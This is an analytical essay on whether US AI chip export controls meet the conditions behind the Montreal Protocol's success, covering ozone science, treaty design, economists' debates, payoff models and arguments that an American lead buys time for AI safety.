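# Do AI Chip Export Controls Meet the Conditions That Made the Montreal Protocol Work?

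## The ozone treaty and the chip controls in outline

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer on 16 September 1987 to limit the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty ever and is one of the few treaties that every state has ratified.

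Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make them, chiefly to China. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have partly supported these restrictions. In both the chip controls and the Montreal Protocol, governments try to manage a danger by controlling a product near the point of manufacture. But the Protocol limits every party, including those that proposed it, whereas the states imposing chip controls deny a product to named rivals while continuing to make and use it themselves. Whether the conditions behind the treaty's success carry over to the chip controls is therefore an open question.

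### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B light, which damages DNA and causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and are barely toxic. Industry adopted them for their stability, using them in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in aerosol sprays and foams.

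That stability is also why CFCs damage the ozone layer. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains, CFCs circulate for decades in the lowest layer of the atmosphere without breaking down or reacting with anything. Some drift up into the stratosphere, where, above most of the ozone, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). Together, these reactions turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in an inactive compound. Bromine, which comes from the halons in fire extinguishers among other sources, works similarly and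 does more damage per atom.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism for CFCs in 1974. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, treats their paper as the first exploration of the risk. They based their hypothesis on laboratory chemistry and estimates of industrial CFC emissions, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone.

In 1985, British Antarctic Survey scientists measuring from the ground at Halley Research Station reported that the ozone above them thinned drastically every spring. The loss was worse than the hypothesis had led anyone to expect, and satellite data then showed that it covered the whole continent. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, where 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Before 1979 nobody had recorded a value under 220, and the "ozone hole" is the area where the value falls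 below that level, so it still contains some ozone. By NASA's figures, the yearly minimum over Antarctica was 194 in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica because of its weather. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over the continent, which grows cold enough for thin clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that light splits easily, and when the sun returns in spring the chlorine destroys ozone very fast. Most of the chlorine comes from industry (NASA puts the human share at about 80 percent), but the size of the hole each year also depends on how cold and stable the vortex was.

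### What the Protocol requires

Governments had already agreed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research and future measures but imposed no cuts. The Protocol added the cuts two years later. It originally covered five CFCs and three halons. Industrialised parties had to freeze their CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels by mid-1993 and 50 percent by mid-1998. For halons they only had to freeze, from 1992. Later meetings turned the halving into a complete phase-out and added many more chemicals.

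The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption of a substance as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90, regardless of who uses the substance or when. The treaty weights each substance's tonnage by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), the ozone that a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Limits apply to the weighted total for a group of chemicals, so a party can choose which chemicals in the group to cut first.

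Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how the parties support these limits. They report data every year and restrict trade in the controlled substances with states outside the treaty. At least every four years they review the controls, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. Developing countries that meet the treaty's criteria ("Article 5 countries") also have binding targets, but with later deadlines, and a Multilateral Fund has helped them pay for the change since the early 1990s. The parties have amended the Protocol five times. The latest amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, extends it beyond ozone protection to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses but are powerful greenhouse gases. WMO counted 164 ratifications of the amendment in September 2025.

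The Protocol has 198 parties. It has nearly ended the production and consumption of the substances it controls, with about 99 percent phased out according to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs already in the air last for decades. The same assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, provided that current policies stay in place. These dates are due for revision. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, has posted the executive summary of the next edition on its page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) and expects to publish the core report at the end of 2026. NASA's account of the 2026 ozone hole already puts the Antarctic return in the 2070s, but gives no basis for the later date.

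The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex, and think it would probably have been even larger without the fall in ozone-depleting substances.

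The treaty's limits also leave out ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material, or feedstock, for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent of this material would escape and that its use would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. The study estimates that, at current rates, this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery in 2066 without the delay, whereas the 2022 assessment gives 2040 for the world outside the poles. The study is presumably using a different measure of recovery, so its estimate does not mean that the 2040 date has slipped by three decades.

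### AI accelerators and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built to do the arithmetic of training and using AI very fast. Accelerators are also called GPUs (graphics processing units) because most descend from chips that drew images for video games. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying tables of numbers. Because the individual multiplications hardly depend on one another, an accelerator can use most of its silicon for thousands of simple units that multiply and add at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few streams of varied instructions.

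Even so, one chip is far too slow to train a large model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that it released in July 2024. It used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, each of which performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed, the training would take a single H100 about 3,000 years, compared with about ten weeks for 16,000 of them. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, because each holds only part of the model or sees only part of the data, so the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

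No single company makes an accelerator from start to finish. A designer, such as Nvidia or AMD in the United States, designs the chip and owns the product but does not manufacture it. A foundry makes the chip on silicon wafers, and TSMC in Taiwan has made most of the leading accelerators. Foundries depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on the silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), comes from ASML and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Accelerators sit idle while they wait for data, so their makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. They buy this memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. American companies supply chip design software and many of the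 other machines in a foundry. A government with authority over any of these steps has some control over the finished chip.

### How the US export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Its basic tool is the licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology in which each entry has a code (3A090 for advanced AI chips), and it specifies the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. The requirement also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

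Some requirements depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do. Anyone sending goods under US jurisdiction to a company or other organisation on the Entity List needs a licence, often even for goods that other customers in the same country can buy freely. BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to the list in 2019. End-use controls depend on how the goods will be used. In November 2026, for instance, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China.

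A licence requirement stops short of a ban, and its strictness depends on the policy officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows that the case is special, and few exporters will plan a business around such exceptions. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the list of controlled goods.

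These controls would achieve little if they covered only American goods, because an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can reach a customer in China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that makes it depends on equipment that is. Nearly every advanced foundry relies on such equipment. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different purposes. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the version for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide after the changes of November 2026.

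### The rule of October 2022

BIS combined these tools in a rule that it released on 7 October 2022. One part required exporters to get a licence to send China any finished chip that passed two thresholds at once, or any computer containing such a chip. The thresholds were a computing speed of 4,800, in the unit that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold.

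Another part of the rule dealt with China's ability to make its own chips. It required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that produced advanced processors or memory, and it stopped American citizens and residents from supporting those factories without permission. BIS said it would presume denial for factories owned by Chinese companies and review applications for factories owned by multinationals case by case. The rule also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and widened the foreign direct product rule.

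BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, to improve autonomous military systems, and to commit human rights abuses. Four years later, Morrison Foerster describe a wider aim of limiting the computing that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models "for military and civilian purposes". Under either account, the rule was not meant to reduce the number of AI chips in the world or in American hands.

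### Why people compare the two

CFCs and AI accelerators are both physical goods that a small number of companies know how to make. The Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when concern about the ozone hole began, and several stages of the advanced chip supply chain have fewer companies than that. Officials can in principle count such goods, weigh or rate them, and stop them at a border, which is much harder with a computer program. BIS has just withdrawn the control it introduced in January 2025 on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both regimes also rest on numerical limits that governments can tighten in steps as knowledge or technology changes. The parties to the Protocol went from a freeze to a halving to a phase-out, and BIS has extended the chip rules repeatedly since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster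 put it.

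## The conditions credited with the Montreal Protocol's success

Production of ozone-depleting substances has almost ended since 1987, but scholars disagree about how much of the decline the treaty caused and which of its features mattered. Negotiators can hope to write similar rules for other products if the treaty's rules changed what governments did. If governments instead gave up CFCs because doing so was cheap and protected their own citizens, a treaty on another product will work only where restraint is similarly attractive.

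### American self-interest

Sunstein explains the Protocol's success by comparing it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States refused to ratify. In his account, American decisions largely determined how both treaties fared, and American officials decided by weighing the costs and benefits to their own country. Reagan's officials disagreed about CFCs in 1987. The Office of Management and Budget doubted that strict controls were worthwhile, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, on either the industry's estimate of the cost or EPA's. Sunstein also reports EPA's own figures for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

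| | All parties carry out the Protocol | The United States carries it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The EPA projected that ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs were halved. By these estimates, the benefits to the United States would have been about 65 times its costs even if no other country had acted.

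But the United States could not have saved the ozone layer by acting alone. EPA expected that without any controls, the layer would be 15.7 percent thinner by 2050 and 50 percent thinner by 2100. American action alone would have reduced the expected loss to 10.4 percent in 2050 but only to 49 percent in 2100, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. With the treaty, the expected loss was 1.9 percent in 2050 and 1.2 percent in 2100. The United States could therefore protect itself for some decades at low cost, but it needed other countries for longer protection.

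Sunstein concludes that CFCs did not present a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by refusing restraint whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all showed restraint. The United States gained from restraint whatever other countries did. He still sees several uses for a treaty. Some governments would make large cuts only if others did, and developing countries saw too little gain to act without payment. Companies were keener to develop substitutes if they could expect to sell them worldwide. Governments also learned from the negotiations about a danger that some of them might otherwise have neglected.

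Sunstein's global estimate builds on a 1997 Canadian study, which implies benefits of about $1.13 trillion between 1987 and 2060 against costs of $235 billion. Those benefits are smaller than EPA's figure for the United States alone, at least partly because EPA counted deaths over a further century. Benefits far exceed costs in both estimates, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the period counted.

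The lawyer Daniel Magraw, in a reply printed with Sunstein's article, criticises cost-benefit analysis as a method and argues that Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone loss and climate change. Europe is also a problem for Sunstein's theory. Britain's population was vulnerable to skin cancer too, yet its government opposed deep cuts, partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC producer. Sunstein suggests that European governments misjudged their own costs and benefits. They may have, but if perceived interests can differ so much from real ones, we cannot use a table like EPA's to predict which governments will join. The American calculation was also unusually easy. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, so when it began to press for international controls in 1983, it was asking other countries to do what it had already done.

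### Barrett's three requirements

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) gives more credit to the Montreal Protocol's rules. He argues that a climate treaty must get states to join, get members to comply, and require deep cuts, all at once. A treaty that manages only one or two of these will fail, because gains on one tend to come at the expense of another. Nearly every state has joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and all members comply, but it requires no cuts. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs before they would ratify. Granting it kept them in the treaty but weakened its limits.

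Compliance is difficult to enforce because a sovereign state has to accept its own punishment. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. But the country also had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty.

According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol avoided these problems partly by limiting consumption as well as production, which reduces the gain from moving a factory to a country outside the treaty. Its cuts are permanent, whereas Kyoto's lasted five years. Poorer countries get later deadlines and payments but must reach the same end point as rich ones. Barrett considers the main incentive to join and comply to be the threat to cut off trade with outsiders, both in the controlled substances and in products containing them. The threat was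 credible because governments that had restricted their own industries had good reason to keep out competitors' CFCs, and he notes that the parties never had to carry it out.

A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* describes two problems that the threat of trade restrictions solved. One is free riding, in which a state keeps using CFCs while benefiting from the ozone layer that others protect. The other is assurance, in which a state is willing to cut its use only if it is confident that enough others will too. The trade measures depended on a quorum of countries joining first, so no government had to start a boycott alone.

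Barrett credits the starting conditions as well as the protocol's rules. He calls those conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harms every country, the damage was large, replacing the chemicals was cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements. But he insists that success was not inevitable and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

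### Negotiation and expert advice

Sunstein takes much of his history from two detailed accounts of the negotiations, *Ozone Diplomacy* by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and *Protecting the Ozone Layer* by Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy. Parson gives most of the credit for the 50 percent cut to American officials who took an extreme position, proposing cuts of 95 percent, and held it through months of opposition at home and abroad. The European Community wanted only a freeze. On this view, a less stubborn delegation might have won much less, even though the costs and benefits were the same.

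Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the article on control measures for the United States, also remembers an outcome that depended on individuals. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he describes a stalemate in which the Americans wanted to limit consumption and the Europeans only production. Europe exported about 40 percent of what it made, so under a production limit it could have cut exports and kept its own users supplied. Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. EPA objected, but Reinstein overruled it because he thought a treaty everyone could accept was better than the one EPA wanted.

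Scientific evidence also pushed the talks forward. The discovery of the ozone hole made them more urgent, and in 1986 an assessment by NASA and the WMO concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Sunstein also cites the Ozone Trends Panel's finding that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. But the panel reported in 1988, after governments had adopted the Protocol, so its finding can help explain only why they ratified and later tightened it.

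Technical advice became a permanent part of the treaty. In 1988, governments set up a technical and economic panel, with members from both government and industry, to assess which chemicals users could give up and when. Industry representatives also sat behind Reinstein during some of the talks and answered his questions. When someone proposed controlling a second form of the solvent trichloroethane in 1990, they told him that this form had different uses and did not affect ozone. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) thinks that the panel encouraged innovation as well. Once the panel finds a workable alternative, the parties can phase out the old chemical, so a company that develops an alternative can expect the treaty to create a market for it. The arrangement relies on advice from companies with money at stake, which is less of a problem when some of them want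 to sell the replacement.

### Whether the treaty changed what states did

Some economists doubt that the Protocol changed much, because many countries cut their CFC emissions before it obliged them to, and by more than it required. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, set out the theory behind this doubt before arguing against it. A state can benefit from a treaty without joining, so a treaty attracts many members only if the cuts cost each of them little compared with its own gain. But states in that position would have made the cuts anyway, so a treaty with many members only formalizes what they would have done without it. Barrett himself suggested in 1994 that the Protocol might not have improved much on what states would have done on their own. His later account allows the treaty a larger effect because the threat of losing trade makes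 it costly to stay out.

The economists Todd Sandler and James Murdoch tested the theory on the cuts of the late 1980s. They treated the ozone layer as a pure public good, one that everybody enjoys whether or not they help to protect it. If each government simply chooses the level of protection that suits it, given what the others do, then richer countries should make larger cuts, in an almost straight-line relationship with income. In a 1994 working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences in countries' cuts. They concluded that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Their method gave a different result for a European treaty on sulphur emissions, which they attributed to sulphur falling unevenly, so that a country's gain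 depends on where it is.

Wagner (2009) re-examined this 1997 argument in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* He found that most of the original emissions data were estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The estimation method seemed to have created the link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with UNEP's data, he could reject the linear relationship.

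Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments in the 1980s would have acted on the figures available at the time, which Murdoch and Sandler had used. They also warned that UNEP's data may include stocks that large producers built up before switching to substitutes. Their first point is somewhat persuasive about what governments believed about each other, but the theory has to explain what countries actually cut, and a filled-in estimate is poor evidence of that. Their second point is a reason to distrust Wagner's figures too, which leaves the 1997 result unproven.

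Swanson and Mason reached the opposite conclusion by considering what would have happened later. They used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew of the danger but had no binding treaty. CFC production rose with income per person until income reached about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, then fell. Projecting this pattern forward, they estimated that production would have tripled over fifty years without the Protocol, mostly because poorer countries were still far below the turning point. This long extrapolation from thirteen years of data assumes that governments would have kept responding to the danger as they did before most of them knew of the ozone hole, so it probably overstates how much production they would have allowed.

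Both sides can be partly right, since Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts in the first few years and Swanson and Mason projected half a century. Rich countries might well have made their early cuts without a treaty, while poorer ones would have used more CFCs as they grew. EPA's projections follow the same pattern, with American action alone helping considerably by 2050 but hardly at all by 2100. On this reading, the treaty mattered most for countries that were not yet heavy users of the chemicals.

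Ratification records do not settle the matter either. In *Why cooperate?* (not Barrett's book of the same title), Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as an explanation. But countries might have had no wish to free ride because cutting CFCs suited them, or because the threat to their trade had made free riding unattractive.

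### Eight conditions and their tests

The rival accounts yield eight conditions that another regime can be tested against. Some describe the problem and others the treaty.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| A shared gain from restraint | Each state whose restraint matters expects to be better off if all of them, itself included, accept the limit than if none does. |
| Few producers whose interests can be aligned | A small number of firms make the product, and they can expect to do at least as well under the limit as without it. |
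| A countable controlled quantity | Officials can add up the product in a unit that tracks the harm and can limit the total. |
| Reporting and independent detection | Parties report their quantities, and others can discover a false report without the reporting party's help. |
| Few ways around the limit | Those bound by the limit cannot cause the same harm through places, uses or stocks that it leaves out. |
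| Acceptable substitutes | Users can meet the same need with something that does not cause the harm, at a cost they will accept. |
| Limits that tighten on a schedule and last | The limits have no expiry date, and producers can foresee when and how they will tighten. |
| Trade measures, unequal duties and compensation that draw outsiders in | A state outside does better by joining, because outsiders lose trade and poorer members get easier terms or money. |

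Substitutes are easy to confuse with ways around the limit on CFCs, because both give users what they want despite it. A refrigerator that runs on a chemical harmless to ozone uses a substitute, while one filled with CFCs from a country outside the treaty gets around the limit, because the ozone loss continues.

The last condition combines three devices because Barrett thinks they depend on each other. Payments cover a developing country's losses from joining, and the threat of trade restrictions gives it a further reason not to stay out. He argues that the threat was legitimate only because the terms were fair and every party had a say in them.

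### Which conditions are necessary

Sunstein comes close to saying that powerful states will restrain themselves only if they gain from it. He predicts that the United States will ratify a climate treaty only if the perceived costs fall or the perceived benefits rise. Developing countries saw no such gain in giving up CFCs, and he thinks they had to be compensated.

Barrett considers his three requirements necessary, but they are results a treaty must achieve, and more than one set of rules might achieve them. He insists that the rules include incentives to join and comply, and permanent obligations that can be tightened. He values limits on consumption mainly because they reduce leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. He treats the small number of CFC producers as good luck, but thinks negotiators can look for similarly concentrated industries elsewhere. For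 instance, he suggests a separate climate agreement for aluminium because ten companies make more than half of it.

None of these accounts gives much weight to counting and detection, perhaps because both were fairly easy for CFCs. But nobody can enforce a limit without knowing who has broken it, so both are probably necessary for any treaty that relies on enforcement, even though they explain little about why governments wanted the Montreal Protocol. Barrett touches on this when he explains why trade restrictions would be harder to use for climate change. Customs officers can check whether a product contains a CFC, but two identical products can have very different carbon footprints.

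A single success is weak evidence for any of these rankings. The Protocol came close to meeting all eight conditions, so the outcome would look the same whether all of them were essential or only two. Eight conditions, each either met or unmet, allow 256 combinations, and these scholars compare only a few treaties. Kyoto is the usual comparison, but it differed from Montreal in its costs, its time limits, the number of gases it covered and its penalties, so its failure cannot show which difference mattered. Kyoto also had numerical limits, regular reporting and lighter duties for developing countries, so those conditions are not enough by themselves.

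The effect of the trade threat is the hardest to assess. Nobody had to carry it out, and Barrett infers from this that it worked perfectly. If Murdoch and Sandler are right, it may have made little difference, at least among the rich countries that made the early cuts. Reinstein recalls that negotiators wanted to warn countries such as South Korea that they would not profit from staying out, which shows the threat's purpose but not how much effect it had.

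By Sunstein's count, more than half of the sixty or so countries at the Montreal meeting were developing countries, but Reinstein remembers them as playing almost no part before the London meeting of 1990. The parties created the expert panel on technology in 1988 and agreed on the fund for developing countries in 1990. Both came too late to explain why the industrialised countries agreed in 1987 to halve their CFCs, but they may explain why the halving became a complete phase-out and why nearly every other country eventually joined.

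## Denying chips to rivals compared with limiting every producer

The Montreal Protocol is a common limit, while the chip controls are a form of denial. A common limit caps how much of a product both state A and state B can use, while denial by A caps only B's use. The caps in a common limit can differ between states, as they did for the developing countries covered by Article 5 of the Protocol.

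The American rule of November 2026 restricts chip sales by destination and buyer. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. An exporter could therefore need a licence to supply one data centre in a Malaysian city but not another that ordered the same chips and had a qualifying American parent. BIS sets no ceiling on how many chips American companies may install.

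### A payoff table for each

Suppose countries A and B both make CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 1 and prevents 3 in damage to each country, because they share the same ozone layer. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, compared with neither country acting. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B gives up CFCs | B keeps CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| A gives up CFCs | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| A keeps CFCs | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

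Here A does better by giving up CFCs whatever B does, which is how Sunstein describes the American position. If the cost were 4 instead of 1, the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prefer joint restraint (2 each) to none, but each does best if only the other cuts. In both versions, A's cut is worth 3 to B. By EPA's estimates, the United States would gain about $2.2 trillion more if every country cut than if it cut alone.

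Suppose country A makes AI chips and a rival, country B, wants to buy a batch. If A sells, its companies earn 2 and B's companies gain 4 from using the chips. The chips also bring B closer to A in economic and military strength, which is a gain of 3 for B and a loss of 3 for A. If A refuses, B can either go without or buy equivalent chips elsewhere at an extra cost of 3.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
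|---|---|---|
| A sells | −1 | 7 |
| A refuses and B does without | 0 | 0 |
| A refuses and B finds another source | −3 | 4 |

A refuses to sell because a payoff of 0 is better than −1, and B looks for another source because 4 is better than 0. The table gives B no reason to help A enforce the refusal. If B replaces only a fraction *e* of the batch, A's payoff from refusing is −3*e*, which is better than the −1 from selling as long as *e* is below one third. A loses less when its own chips are smuggled to B than when B buys from a competing supplier, because A's manufacturer still gets paid.

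The chip controls therefore do not offer China a shared gain from restraint, the condition that did most to bring the United States into the ozone treaty. By contrast, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each lose sales by refusing to supply China and each benefit when the others refuse too, so the three suppliers face something close to a common limit on exports.

The chip table leaves out any danger that AI poses to everybody. Suppose that each batch of chips adds 2 to the damage each country expects, wherever the batch is used. B would then get 5 from buying instead of 7, and would still rather buy. B would prefer to be denied the chips only if it expected each batch to add more than 7. Even then, denying B the chips would reduce the danger only if nobody else used them.

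### Where the refused chips go

When export controls stop Nvidia from filling a Chinese order, TSMC has spare wafers and the memory makers have spare high-bandwidth memory (HBM). World chip output stays the same if other customers are waiting to use that capacity, and falls if none are.

For most of the time since 2023, accelerator makers have had more orders than they could fill. The shortages were mainly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and in advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Much of the production capacity can switch between products. Nvidia's H200, from its Hopper generation, and its newer Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes and use the same generation of HBM. Capacity freed by refusing an H200 order can therefore help fill an American order for Blackwells.

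Chips that Nvidia has already built for China are harder to redirect. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, about $1 billion less than it had forecast, because it could reuse some of the materials in other products.

A larger test began in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Other buyers will probably absorb the capacity, given the queue and the shared components, but they might not if demand for AI chips weakened. Over several years, losing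 Chinese customers might also discourage investment in new plants, while Chinese chipmakers might expand to replace the imports.

Even if the refused chips were never made, the world's total AI computing capacity would change little. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that this capacity had doubled about every seven months since 2022. If denial kept a tenth of it from being built and growth continued at the same rate, the world would reach any given total about one month later (7 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.1 months).

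Denial mostly changes who has the chips, so it would affect China much more than the world total. The German investor article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026 and will add about 1.3 million in 2027. That is 76 percent growth, while the world total would more than triple that year if Epoch's trend continued. The two estimates come from different organisations and may not count the same things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

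### The argument that a lead buys time for caution

American officials have mostly described their aim as staying ahead. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States should seek as large a lead over China as possible in certain technologies, instead of staying only a few generations ahead as before. The Asia Society calls this the "Sullivan Doctrine". Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* also describes the purpose of the chip rules as preserving the American lead. Another stated aim fits poorly with limiting the world's supply. When the Commerce Department announced the rule of November 2026, it said that it also wanted to promote legitimate commercial use of American technology worldwide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

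Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a lead would also make AI safer. His argument has five premises:

1. AI could do enormous harm, and developers can reduce the risk if they have time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could reduce it greatly.
2. If the United States and China are level, neither will take that time. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said in 2025 that both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He accepts the objection to American regulation that China would "just jump ahead".
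3. The two governments cannot yet bind each other. A single law can cover every American company, but no authority stands above the two states. He thinks only compelling evidence of a threat to every country might change their minds.
4. Restricting chips is the best way to keep China behind. Going faster would also preserve the lead, but it would use up the time for caution. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that governments can control.
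5. The leader will spend some of its lead on safety. In Amodei's example, a country two years ahead might use six months to make its own systems safe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", although he had told ChinaTalk that this plan "may be futile".

Amodei also wants a lead for a reason that does not depend on caution. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he says that the controls keep democratic countries at the forefront of AI, and Anthropic argues that democracies should lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI. Someone could accept this argument and still doubt that a lead will make anyone more careful. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so a Chinese shortage of chips helps its business, which is a reason to check the argument's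 premises but not to reject them.

The weakest premise is that the United States would spend its lead on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks the United States must keep its advantage, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will probably use a larger lead to get further ahead. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access, and Amodei proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. But these are one company's actions and proposals, and no American law yet makes developers slow down. On why the United States did not use its earlier lead, Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much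 about the dangers. Even if he is right, that lead is useful now only if it has lasted.

The actual lead is also much shorter than two years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind in December 2026. The article argues that a six-month American pause need not use up most of that lead, because Chinese developers depend on American ones for some of their progress. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already proved. Without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less American progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This supports Amodei's conclusion, but it also means that the United States might be able to act with some caution without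 stricter chip controls.

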